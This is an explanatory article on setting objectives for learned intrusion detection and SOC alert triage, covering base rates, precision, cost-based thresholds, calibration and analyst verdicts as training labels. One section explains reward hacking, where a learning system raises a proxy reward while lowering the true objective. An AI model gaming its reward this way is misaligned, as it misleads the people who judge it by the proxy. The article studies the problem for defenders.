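# Setting objectives for learned intrusion detection and alert triage, and how proxies such as alert counts fail

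## What a security classifier is asked to do, and how the request becomes a training signal

Intrusion detection means watching computers and networks for signs that someone has broken in or is trying to. In most large organisations, a team called the security operations centre (SOC) does this work, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. An alert is a notice from a detection system that an event, such as a login, a network connection or a file download, may be part of an attack. Detection systems raise far more alerts than a team can read, and machine learning is used to help at two points. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) separates upstream detection, where software selects which events raise an alert, from downstream screening, where software selects which alerts reach an analyst. A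 learned system at either point is usually a classifier, a model that takes a description of an event or an alert and returns a category, generally by first computing a numerical score.

An organisation can easily put its security goal into words. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives the goal of network defence as minimising disruption by adversaries while legitimate users carry on as normal. A training algorithm cannot work from that sentence because it needs a number for each example or action, and people have to choose that number.

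### One event, from sensor to response

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, worked with the nine-person SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois and reconstructed one break-in from its logs. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021 an attacker connected to a database server through an account with no password. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server, and it began to scan other machines on the internet.

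The sensor in this case was Zeek, an open-source program that monitors network traffic. A classifier would take a record of the traffic, reduce it to features (the port, the volume of data, how many machines the same source has contacted in the last few seconds) and compute a score for how much the event resembles an attack. The Illinois centre instead used hand-written rules, which test a condition directly without computing a score. Both methods use a threshold, such as a score of 0.9 or a count of machines contacted. No rule fired on the break-in itself, and by the time the first alert went out, at 03:44, the server had contacted 250 machines in five seconds.

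Alerts then go to a security information and event management system (SIEM), which gathers alerts and logs from many tools. Triage, which begins there, is deciding which alerts to investigate, in what order, and which to close. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), analysts described asking whether the activity was still going on and which processes the server had been running. The Illinois server had set off 1,100 alerts by 07:11, when an analyst recognised the attack and cut the machine off.

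That was already the response. The disposition, the verdict an analyst records when closing an alert (such as "false positive" or "confirmed attack"), can come before or after the response. Here, confirmation that one of the files was malicious came at about 08:10. The centre blocked outside database access on certain servers that evening and copied the compromised machine for forensic study six weeks later.

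A verdict can affect more than the alert it closes. An analyst tired of a noisy rule can keep closing its alerts one at a time, or narrow the rule so that it no longer fires on that kind of event. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes triage, which acts on the alerts, from narrowing, which permanently changes the rule.

### The basic rates, and two meanings of "false-positive rate"

Every event is either harmless or part of an attack, and either raises an alert or does not. That gives four counts: true positives (TP, attack events with an alert), false negatives (FN, attack events without one), false positives (FP, harmless events with an alert) and true negatives (TN, harmless events without one). The rates follow:

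- Base rate: the share of all events that belong to an attack.
- Detection rate, also known as recall or true-positive rate: the share of attack events that raise an alert, TP / (TP + FN).
- False-positive rate: the share of harmless events that raise an alert, FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision: the share of alerts that are real attacks, TP / (TP + FP).

A SOC has to add its alert budget to these, which is the number of alerts its analysts can investigate in a given time. An automatic blocking system in Illinois handled 44.9% of the alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, but about 13,764 a day still remained.

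Practitioners often use "false-positive rate" for the share of alerts that are false, FP / (TP + FP), which is one minus precision. The training site TryHackMe teaches this usage, and the walkthrough *[THM] SOC Metrics and Objectives* gives the formula as false positives divided by total alerts. *The Value of a False Positive. Part Two* (Moore, 2024), a post on a security vendor's blog, computes a "true positive rate" over all alerts, where a statistician would divide by all attacks. The analyst quoted in the title of the study by Alahmadi and colleagues was also talking about 99% of the alarms in the queue. The statistical false-positive rate divides by all harmless events, including the huge number that raise no alert, so the two rates differ greatly when attacks are rare. A detector can flag well under one per cent of harmless events and still fill a queue almost entirely with false alerts.

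Research papers also define their metrics inconsistently. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected published definitions of "false alarm rate" and found both formulas in use, along with several that count missed attacks in the numerator, even though a missed attack raises no alarm. Definitions of "detection rate" also varied, and some authors used the term for precision. One paper compared detection rates from three others that had each calculated the figure differently. From here on, "false-positive rate" means only the share of harmless events that raise an alert.

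The word "false" is also ambiguous. Analysts distinguish a false alarm, where nothing related to security happened, from a benign trigger, where the rule matched what it was meant to match but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. An alert about an outdated version of Java on a machine that the company has decided to keep is a benign trigger. Some alerts are harder to classify. One SOC had a client that apparently sold a folding table, and every sale of a "drop table" triggered the rule for a database attack. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers, so the figure is a poor measure of how often the detector was wrong. Benign triggers were also the largest category in the Illinois data. Of 14.4 million alerts, Yang and colleagues traced 49% to benign triggers, 27% to attacks that failed, and 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%, to attacks that succeeded.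 They could not establish the cause of the remaining 24%.

### The chain of stand-ins

Several substitutes stand between the security goal and the number that a computer works on.

| Link | What it is | Who usually chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | The damage that attacks would have done without the defence, less the disruption that the defence causes | The organisation's leadership |
| Attack caught in time | An intrusion that the SOC finds and stops before serious damage | The SOC manager, or the client's contract |
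| Label | "Attack" or "harmless", attached to each training example | The vendor or data scientist picks the source; analysts often supply the verdicts |
| Loss or reward | The number that training lowers or raises | The data scientist or vendor |
| Figure on a dashboard | A count or rate by which people judge the system and its staff | The SOC manager |

Each row of the table is easier to count than the one above it but leaves something out. Measured by detection rate, the software succeeded in the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, but the attack was not caught in time. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that newly installed software detected the malware and raised an alarm, and that the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

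The label for a triage model is often just an analyst's past disposition of the alert. *CORTEX* (2025) describes the classical approach as learning to rank alerts from earlier analyst decisions. Such a model learns what analysts did, which may differ from what was true. Ndichu and colleagues use separate symbols for the true state of an alert, the analyst's label, and the filter's decision to pass or suppress the alert.

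A loss function turns labels into a training signal by measuring how far the classifier's score for each example is from its label. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. An ordinary loss function treats a missed attack as no worse than a false alert unless someone weights the two errors differently. A reinforcement-learning agent instead learns by acting, and a reward function gives it a number after each action. Hicks and colleagues give typical values for an agent defending a simulated network: −2 when the attacker compromises a machine, −1 when the agent restores one, and +0.1 when it takes no action.

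One person rarely chooses the whole chain, and objectives that different people set separately are unlikely to line up by accident. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, vendors have competed on how few attacks their tools miss, which favours sensitive detectors. The SOC's own staff write many of the rules and tune the thresholds, sometimes after asking a client how much noise it will tolerate. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reported a post in which Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre complained that organisations lean towards dashboard figures that non-specialists can follow. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that managers and analysts disagreed in ways that could put a SOC's effectiveness at risk.

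### Why nobody trains on harm avoided

Harm avoided would be the ideal training signal, but nobody can observe it, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the defence. Even the harm that does occur is a very poor signal.

Successful attacks are rare. The Illinois centre recorded 227 in twenty years, and eleven in the roughly four years that its alert logs cover. A classifier normally needs far more examples than that.

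The losses also become known late. *CORTEX* cites IBM's 2025 figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. In Illinois, the SOC discovered about two thirds of attacks on the day they began, but the investigations took 53 days on average and as many as 253 (from the 28 cases with usable dates). By the time anyone knows the damage, the classifier has scored an enormous number of further events, and someone would have to trace the loss back to the few scores that mattered. It is also hard to measure whether an attack was caught in time, since investigators could establish when the attack had started in only 54% of the 227 cases.

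The worst difficulty is that undetected attacks leave no record. The network alerts could not have revealed four of the eleven recent attacks, and the SOC knows about those four only because other evidence turned up. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alerts of unknown cause may come from attacks that the SOC missed. If nobody notices an attack, its events are likely to enter the training data labelled "harmless", and training then penalises the classifier for flagging them.

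### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Defenders work with proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities used in place of the outcome they want. According to Goodhart's law, an idea that goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. CyberCX's *Measurements that matter* summarises a SOC manager's conference talk about this problem. It can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A measure may follow the outcome closely until people or algorithms start trying to improve the measure itself. Some ways of doing that leave the outcome unchanged, and those are often the easiest.

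Reward hacking is the same trouble in a learning system: it scores well on the reward function without achieving what the designers wrote the function to encourage. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, π, and write J(π) for the total reward that the policy earns on average. A true reward and a proxy are *hackable* if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, π and π′, such that

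J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy but lowers the true objective. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it never lowers the true objective.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and none for the kitchen. This proxy is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of rooms scores lower than another on the proxy while being worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 2). Similarly, if a detector faces three equally harmful kinds of attack and the labels cover only one, it scores higher for catching that one than for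 catching the other two.

If the system may choose among all possible policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two gives every policy the same value. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist in principle. A manager who uses a proxy to choose between two thresholds is therefore safer than a designer who gives the same proxy to an agent that can try any policy, though the manager's proxy may still be hackable.

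Skalse and colleagues also describe how the failure tends to unfold. In earlier experiments, the true and proxy rewards rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so anyone watching only the proxy would have seen steady progress.

Hackability is a strict standard, since a proxy counts as hackable if a bad trade exists anywhere, whether or not training would ever find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It defines reward hacking relative to a base policy under which the proxy and true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than that base policy did. For a SOC, the natural base policy is whatever rules and habits the new model replaces. The comparison still requires some estimate of the true reward, which is the hardest thing for a SOC to get.

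### A running example

In this invented example, a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are attack events. One classifier scores every event, and the SOC can set the alert threshold at either of two values.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.1% |
| Strict | 60% | 0.01% |

One attack can produce many attack events. After a single connection that raised no alert, the intruder in Illinois used the server for 1,069 login attempts elsewhere. One intrusion could therefore easily account for all 100 events in a day, and a classifier could flag most of them but miss the one that let the attacker in. The loose setting raises more alerts and, with that caveat, misses fewer attacks. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed attack does, how much work a false alert creates and how many alerts the analysts can read, none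 of which the table shows.

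## Pricing missed attacks and false alerts

Making a detector's threshold stricter reduces false alerts but increases missed attacks. In the running example, switching from the loose setting to the strict one removes about 900 false alerts a day, but the detector misses 30 more attack events. A supervised detector, which is trained on labelled examples, needs an objective that determines whether that trade is worthwhile.

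### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

Each day, the loose setting flags 90 of the 100 attack events and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 8% of its roughly 1,090 alerts are real attacks. The strict setting flags 60 attack events and about 100 harmless ones, so about 38% of its roughly 160 alerts are real attacks.

Bayes' rule gives the general form. Write p for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false-positive rate. Then

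precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

At the loose setting, the probability that an alert is real is 0.0001 × 0.9 / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001), or 0.083. The rule is easier to reason about in odds. The odds that an alert is real are p/(1 − p) multiplied by D/F. Before any alert, the odds that an event belongs to an attack are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies those odds by 900 at the loose setting and by 6,000 at the strict one. For half of all alerts to be real, D/F would have to reach 9,999.

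Raising the detection rate barely improves precision. If the loose setting caught every attack event, 100 of its 1,100 alerts would be real, a precision of 9%. Cutting its false-positive rate by a factor of ten instead would raise precision to 47%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought this argument to the field. He imagined a site with a few dozen users that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks, were the limiting factor, and he found that several published detectors raised them ten to a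 thousand times too often.

He admitted that the probabilities were assumptions. He also had no experiments on how security staff tolerate false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and mills, which suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. That judgement matters a lot, because choosing by precision alone would always favour the strict setting here and ignore the 30 extra misses.

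### Accuracy and the area under the ROC curve

Accuracy is the share of all events that the classifier gets right. At this base rate it favours a detector that does nothing.

| Policy | False alerts | Missed attack events | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0 | 100 | 99.990% |
| Strict | 100 | 40 | 99.986% |
| Loose | 1,000 | 10 | 99.899% |

Drummond and Holte argued in *Severe Class Imbalance* that a useful classifier has to do appreciably better than a trivial rule such as always choosing the more common class. Neither setting passes that test when measured by accuracy. Accuracy also hides large differences between working detectors. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) compares ways of combining classifiers on 100,000 network flows from CICIDS2017, a public set of recorded traffic. All the methods had an accuracy of 0.995 or 0.996, but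 their average detection rate on the rare attack types (bots, password guessing and web attacks) ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. About 83% of that traffic was normal, so accuracy would be much more misleading on a real network, where attacks are rarer.

The usual replacement is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random attack event scores higher than a random harmless one. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but nearly all of the area comes from thresholds that no SOC could use. In the example, a false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alerts a day, and 99% of the curve's width lies above that rate.

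A second detector that scores 1% of harmless events above every attack event, and the rest below, would have an AUC of 0.99. The detector in the running example has an AUC of about 0.95 if its two settings are joined with straight lines on an ROC plot. The second detector looks better by this measure, but analysts working down its list would read about 10,000 false alerts before reaching the first real one. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) reports a milder case from standard benchmarks, where every detector had a high AUC and the differences between them appeared only in plots of precision against detection rate.

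### Expected cost and the alert rule

The direct approach is to put a price on each error. If a false alert costs C_FP and a missed attack event costs C_FN, then

expected cost per event = (1 − p) × F × C_FP + p × (1 − D) × C_FN.

Suppose a false alert costs $20 of an analyst's time and a missed attack event costs $5,000. The loose setting costs 1,000 × $20 plus 10 × $5,000, or $70,000 a day. The strict setting costs 100 × $20 plus 40 × $5,000, or $202,000 a day, which is nearly three times as much even though its precision and accuracy are better.

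The same prices give a rule for a single event. Let q be the probability that the event belongs to an attack. Alerting costs (1 − q) × C_FP on average, because the alert is wasted only if the event is harmless. Staying silent costs q × C_FN. Alerting is therefore cheaper when

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

At these prices the threshold is 20/5,020, or about 0.4%, so an analyst should look at an event even when the odds are about 250 to 1 that nothing is wrong. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the best decision can be to act as if one class is true even when another is more probable. Maximizing accuracy amounts to assuming that both errors cost the same, which puts the threshold at 50%.

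The rule also explains the comparison between the two settings. The loose setting adds 930 alerts to those of the strict one, and 30 of the additional alerts are real, or 3.2%. That is far above 0.4%, so they are worth reading. They would stop being worth it if a miss cost less than $600, since 900 extra false alerts cost $18,000 and prevent 30 misses. Repeating the calculation for the two extreme policies gives the whole range, with a false alert still at $20:

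| Cost of one missed attack event | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below $33 | Never alert |
| $33 to $600 | Strict |
| $600 to about $2 million | Loose |
| Above about $2 million | Investigate every event |

This comparison depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that damage adds up event by event. If all 100 attack events came from a single intrusion, and analysts stopped it as soon as they investigated any one of them, they would stop it under either setting. The strict setting would then cost $2,000 and the loose one $20,000.

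The other assumption is that analysts read every alert. Suppose they can read only 200 a day and take them in no particular order. They would read 18% of the loose setting's alerts and find about 16 of the 100 attack events, at a total cost of roughly $421,000. The strict setting would still cost $202,000, because analysts can read all 160 of its alerts. So Axelsson's worry about false alarms still holds after the cost calculation, but the reason is that analysts can read only so many alerts.

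### Why the rule needs calibrated probabilities

The alert rule compares a ratio of costs with a probability, but a classifier's score is often not a usable probability. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 0.4% of the events scored 0.4% are attacks. Suppose the classifier scored the loose setting's 930 additional alerts at 0.32%, a tenth of their true probability of 3.2%. The rule would discard all of them, and the daily cost would rise from $70,000 to $202,000, even though the classifier ranked events as well as before.

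A common cause of bad calibration is the training data. Developers often train on a set with far more attacks than the network will see, because a classifier learns little from 100 examples in a million. If p₀ is the share of attacks in the training set, the correction is

odds on the network = odds from the classifier × [p / (1 − p)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

A classifier trained on equal numbers of attack and harmless events might give an event a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 100 events in a million are attacks, the corrected probability is 0.09%, which is below the 0.4% threshold for an alert. The raw score would have to be about 97.6% to reach that threshold. Elkan's proof of the correction assumes that only the proportions of attack and harmless events differ between training and use, and that each kind of event looks the same as before. This assumption fails when new software is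 added to the network or attackers change their behaviour.

Developers can also apply the costs during training. Elkan gives a formula for rebalancing the training set so that a classifier with the usual 50% threshold makes cost-sensitive decisions. If a false alert costs $20 and a missed attack costs $5,000, the developer would keep one harmless event in 250. Elkan advises against rebalancing for the standard methods he examined, because it had little effect on what they learned. He recommends training on the data as they are and applying the cost threshold afterwards. A SOC can then change its prices without retraining the classifier.

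Calibration is not enough to make a detector useful. In the running example, a model that gives every event a probability of 0.01% is perfectly calibrated but detects nothing. Calibration is also not necessary across the whole range of probabilities. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, a paper about medical prediction, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out that for one known pair of costs, the probabilities need only fall on the correct side of the threshold. In intrusion detection, though, the threshold is so low that calibration near it is hard to check. Among 1,000 events with a true probability of 0.4%, a SOC should expect about four attacks, so the check requires a great many events with reliable labels.

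### When the costs are unknown: ceilings and budgets

Neyman-Pearson classification avoids prices by capping one error rate and minimizing the other. With a cap of 0.05% on the false-positive rate, only the strict setting qualifies. The method also allows random mixing, and applying the loose threshold to a random 44% of events and the strict one to the rest would bring the false-positive rate to exactly 0.05% and detect 73% of attack events. In practice, a SOC would look for an intermediate threshold.

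Neyman-Pearson classification needs neither the costs nor the base rate, but it controls only one of the two error rates. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) notes that the other can be large, and studies classifiers that may decline to decide. A triage model that passes doubtful alerts to a person is one such classifier. Its error rates have to count only the cases it decided, since a model can make few errors by rarely deciding.

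Someone still has to choose the ceiling, and a false-positive rate is a poor guide to workload. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), on detecting attacks in industrial plants, converts the rate into a daily number of false alarms. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day. The loose setting in the running example has the same rate but produces 1,000 false alarms. The study's ceiling was fixed before any results were seen, so it could not be chosen to make the detector look good.

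A SOC usually knows its alert budget better than its costs. With a budget of B alerts, it can rank alerts by score and measure the fraction of the top B that are real, which is the precision within the budget. In the running example with a budget of 200, the top 160 alerts are those of the strict setting and contain 60 attack events. The next 40 would add one or two more if they resembled the other alerts that the loose setting adds. Precision within the budget would then be about 31%, and analysts would find 61 attack events instead of the 16 they would find by reading the loose queue at random. *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (2026) uses recall within the top K alerts, which divides the same count by the number of confirmed attack alerts. For a fixed budget and set of alerts, a ranking with higher precision within the budget also has higher recall.

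Some designers set a minimum precision instead. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) uses one threshold that catches as much as possible while keeping precision at 90% or more, and another that catches as much as possible within a fixed number of alerts per 10,000 transactions. A 90% minimum would rule out both settings of the running example. To meet it while detecting 60 attack events, the detector could raise at most six false alerts a day.

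Precision within a budget also has weaknesses. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited detectors that look for attacks in records of how programs, files and network connections interact. They note that researchers normally pick the top B alerts after the whole test period is over. A SOC working day by day cannot do that, because it has to choose today's alerts before it has tomorrow's scores. Sixty correct alerts may also all belong to one intrusion while another goes unnoticed, so Moon and colleagues separately report the share of attack campaigns with at least one correct alert.

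Moon and colleagues' audit found a much larger problem in how one detector, ThreaTrace, reached its published precision of 93.8%. ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms on a test machine, but only seven (0.7%) were on items that its own label list marked as part of an attack. The published scoring credited labelled items within two steps of an alarm and ignored false alarms within the same distance of a labelled item. This gave 12,847 credited detections out of 13,690, a ratio that no longer measured the precision of the alarms an analyst would read. Moon and colleagues do not claim to know which items were truly malicious, but a designer could still improve the published figure without making the alarm list more precise.

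A detector with a fixed alert budget also finds a smaller share of attacks as an organisation grows. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) multiplied the simulated machines and traffic by ten while holding the budget constant. One tuned method's share of attacks found fell from 0.62 to 0.32, although its computation per event stayed flat. A large increase in missed attacks can therefore go unnoticed when the alert budget is unchanged.

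### From decision trees to triage displays

Cost-based objectives are nearly as old in this field as the base-rate argument. John Gaffney and Jacob Ulvila published a decision analysis in 2001, and Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, extended it to pairs of detectors. They treat the response to an alarm as a choice of its own: after an alarm, or after silence, the administrator takes whichever action is cheaper. With C as the ratio of the cost of a miss to that of a false alarm, the expected cost per event is

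min{C(1 − D)p, (1 − F)(1 − p)} + min{CDp, F(1 − p)}.

The first term covers events without an alarm, and the second covers events with one. For the loose setting, where C is 250, the sum is 0.0035 false-alert costs per event, which again comes to $70,000 a day. Because each term takes a minimum, the formula also shows when the detector is not worth consulting. This happens when attacks are so rare that the administrator should ignore its alarms, or so common that the administrator should respond to every event.

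Ulvila and Gaffney tried the method on conditions from a 1998 test sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which simulated traffic from an air force base and included 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. They assumed that a miss cost 500 times as much as a false alarm. At its best setting, one detector had a detection rate of 72% and a false-positive rate of 0.015%. Adding a second detector, which was worse at every setting, cut the expected cost from 0.009 to about 0.005. That saving depends on the two detectors making errors independently, which real detectors watching the same traffic may not do. Ulvila and Gaffney rejected both the area under the ROC curve and false-alarm rates as measures of effectiveness, because which detector is better depends on costs and on how often attacks happen.

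In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2002), Lee, Fan and colleagues replaced the single cost of a miss with separate costs for each kind of attack. They distinguished damage cost, response cost and the computing cost of running the detector. Gaining full control of a machine had a base damage cost of 100 and a response cost of 40 or 60, while a probe (scanning a network for weaknesses) had a base damage cost of 2 and a response cost of 5 or 7. They multiplied these by the importance of the target, from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. Their system responded only when the damage cost was at least as large as the response cost, and otherwise logged the event.

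Six models were trained on 80% of the DARPA data and tested on the rest. Ignoring every attack would have cost 38,256 units, and perfect decisions would have cost 24,046. When the models responded to every attack they predicted, they cost between 27,105 and 28,255 units. Adding the cost rule reduced this to between 24,646 and 25,776. Error rates, all below 0.2%, were a poor guide to cost. The most accurate model, with an error rate of 0.085%, cost slightly more than one with an error rate of 0.122%.

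The saving in that result depends largely on the costs Lee and colleagues assigned. Probes are the only attacks on their list that cost more to answer than they do in damage, so the saving comes from ignoring apparent probes. But a probe can be the first step of a break-in, and they priced each step as a separate attack. Whether a SOC would save money depends on whether ignoring the probe makes the later steps harder to catch.

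Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the same threshold rule to what an analyst sees on the screen. They took the test portion of UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network traffic, and treated each record as one alert to escalate or close. A miss cost 10 units and a false alert 1, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or 9.1%. They trained two ordinary classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and compared three ways of using the scores:

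- Baseline: escalate when the raw score is at least 50%.
- Misaligned: show the raw score, and assume that a cautious analyst escalates only at 70% or more.
- Aligned: calibrate the score, and escalate at 9.1% or more, or whenever the probability lies between 45% and 55%.

To calibrate the scores, they fitted an S-shaped curve for the logistic regression and a rising step function for the random forest.

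| Classifier | Display | Misses | False alerts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

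The aligned rule cut the cost by a factor of about 6 for one classifier and 15 for the other. Chowdhury and Tanvir report that it also gave the lowest cost at ratios between 5:1 and 20:1. These gains are large, but smaller than the "orders of magnitude" claimed in the abstract. The misaligned display was also less consistently harmful than they suggest. With the random forest, misses hardly changed and the cost fell slightly.

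The experiment represents each of its three displays as a formula and involved no analysts, so it can't show how people react to a confidence score. A study with 40 participants is planned. The experiment also changes calibration and threshold together without testing raw scores at the 9.1% threshold, so it can't show how much calibration contributed. The special treatment of uncertain alerts had no effect, because every probability between 45% and 55% is already above that threshold.

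The benchmark also made it unusually easy to trade false alerts for prevented misses. Moving the logistic regression from the baseline to the aligned rule added 7,437 false alerts and prevented 21,407 misses, almost three misses per false alert. In the running example, moving from strict to loose adds 30 false alerts for each miss it prevents. The experiment supports the arithmetic of the threshold rule, but its savings are weak evidence of what the rule would save on a network where attacks are rare.

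### The objection that nobody knows what a miss costs

Practitioners can fairly object that the $5,000 in these calculations is made up. A missed event may cause no harm or may lead to the loss of the company's customer database, and no SOC observes enough losses to calculate a reliable average. Lee and colleagues cite risk assessment research that found that attempts to quantify every cost are usually misleading, and they recommend working with the relative sizes of costs.

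The usual reply is that a SOC which refuses to name a price still acts on one. Elkan showed that, for a choice between two actions, the costs of the possible outcomes determine a single probability threshold. The threshold in turn implies relative costs. Alerting at a calibrated probability of t implies that a miss costs (1 − t)/t times as much as a false alert. If a false alert costs $20, a SOC that alerts only at 50% is pricing a missed attack event at $20, and one that alerts only at 90% is pricing it at $2.22. Hardly anyone would defend those prices, which is the best argument for doing the calculation.

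The reply is limited, however, because a choice between two settings gives only a range of prices. Picking the loose one implies a price between $600 and $2 million per miss. If the scores are not calibrated, we can infer even less from the threshold. And a SOC that can read only 200 alerts a day may choose the strict setting because it lacks the staff for the loose one, even if it believes that each miss costs $5,000.

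A range of costs is often enough to make the decision. A manager who thinks a miss costs between $1,000 and $100,000 can choose the loose setting without narrowing the estimate. Drummond and Holte (2005) describe judging classifiers by their expected cost over many possible cost tables, and Flores and colleagues similarly average performance over a bounded range of base rates. To estimate the range, Ulvila and Gaffney suggest pricing a false alarm by listing the steps of the response, and pricing a miss by combining industry surveys with the organisation's own experience.

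The base rate should be doubted at least as much as the price of a miss. If the running example had 10 attack events a day instead of 100, the break-even price would rise from $600 to $6,000. At $5,000 a miss, the strict setting would then be cheaper, at $22,000 a day against $25,000. A SOC estimates its base rate from the attacks it has found, so undercounting attacks favours the strict setting, which finds even fewer of them.

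## Analyst verdicts as training labels

Choosing a threshold by cost requires knowing which past alerts were attacks. In a working SOC, most of that knowledge comes from the verdicts analysts recorded when they closed those alerts. A triage model trained on these verdicts is optimized to agree with the analysts, which is useful only as far as they were right.

### From closed alert to training example

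Many alerts never get a verdict. Software merges duplicates and filters out other alerts, and analysts don't reach everything left in the queue. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which SOCs ignored 62% of all alerts. If a developer leaves the unread alerts out of the training data, the model learns mainly from alerts that the existing ranking put near the top. The developer could instead label the unread alerts harmless, even though no analyst had time to check them.

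An analyst who reads an alert either escalates it or closes it with a code. *CORTEX* uses several thousand investigations from production SOCs as training data and has four codes for alerts that need no action. The last column shows what each code would mean for someone trying to improve the detector.

| Closing code | Meaning | Was the detector wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Benign positive | Suspicious but expected behaviour | No |
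| False positive, logic | The detection rule is flawed | Yes |
| False positive, data | The data were wrong | No, but its input was |
| Undetermined | Not enough evidence | Unknown |

The dataset also groups all four under one label, "non-actionable". A model trained on that label alone cannot learn to distinguish activity an analyst recognised as legitimate from activity nobody could explain. Some of the undetermined alerts may have been attacks.

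The right label also depends on which system the developer is training. If an alert correctly flags an outdated version of Java that the company tolerates, "harmless" is a sensible label for a triage model, because no analyst needs to see the alert. It is a bad label for the detector, because the version was outdated and training on the verdict would teach the detector to stop recognising it. A SOC that records both correct alerts about tolerated software and mistaken alerts as "false positive" can't separate them later.

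### AACT: learning to repeat the analysts' decisions

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that the security company Sophos uses in a SOC serving many client organisations. When an alert seems to be a real threat, analysts add it to an investigation, which groups related alerts and goes to the client with suggested remedies. Any alert they leave out is immediately labelled benign. Alerts in an investigation usually get their final label, malicious or benign, after review.

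AACT predicts the earlier decision, whether an analyst will put the alert into an investigation. An alert that an analyst investigated and found harmless is therefore a positive example, as is any harmless alert that an analyst swept into an investigation along with real ones. The system works as follows:

1. It assigns each alert to a category, using the detector and rule that raised it or, for some outside products, the alert's title with the names of users and machines removed.
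2. It computes how often analysts investigated earlier alerts in the same category, or involving the same user or machine, over the last day, week and 30 days. It does the same for the share that analysts labelled malicious.
3. It adds how long ago the category last appeared and a few fixed facts, such as how far along an attack the alert would be.
4. A gradient-boosted classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, turns these features into a probability that an analyst would investigate.
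5. The system closes alerts below a threshold and ranks the rest. The analysts' decisions on those update the counts within five minutes.

Very little of this describes an attack. The most influential feature was how often analysts had investigated the same category of alert at the same client. Turcotte and colleagues also tried ranking categories by their 30-day investigation rate across all clients, without any classifier. This performed reasonably well, though worse than AACT. A category that a client has never seen gets an investigation rate of zero, the same as one that analysts have always dismissed, so the classifier has to use its other features to tell them apart.

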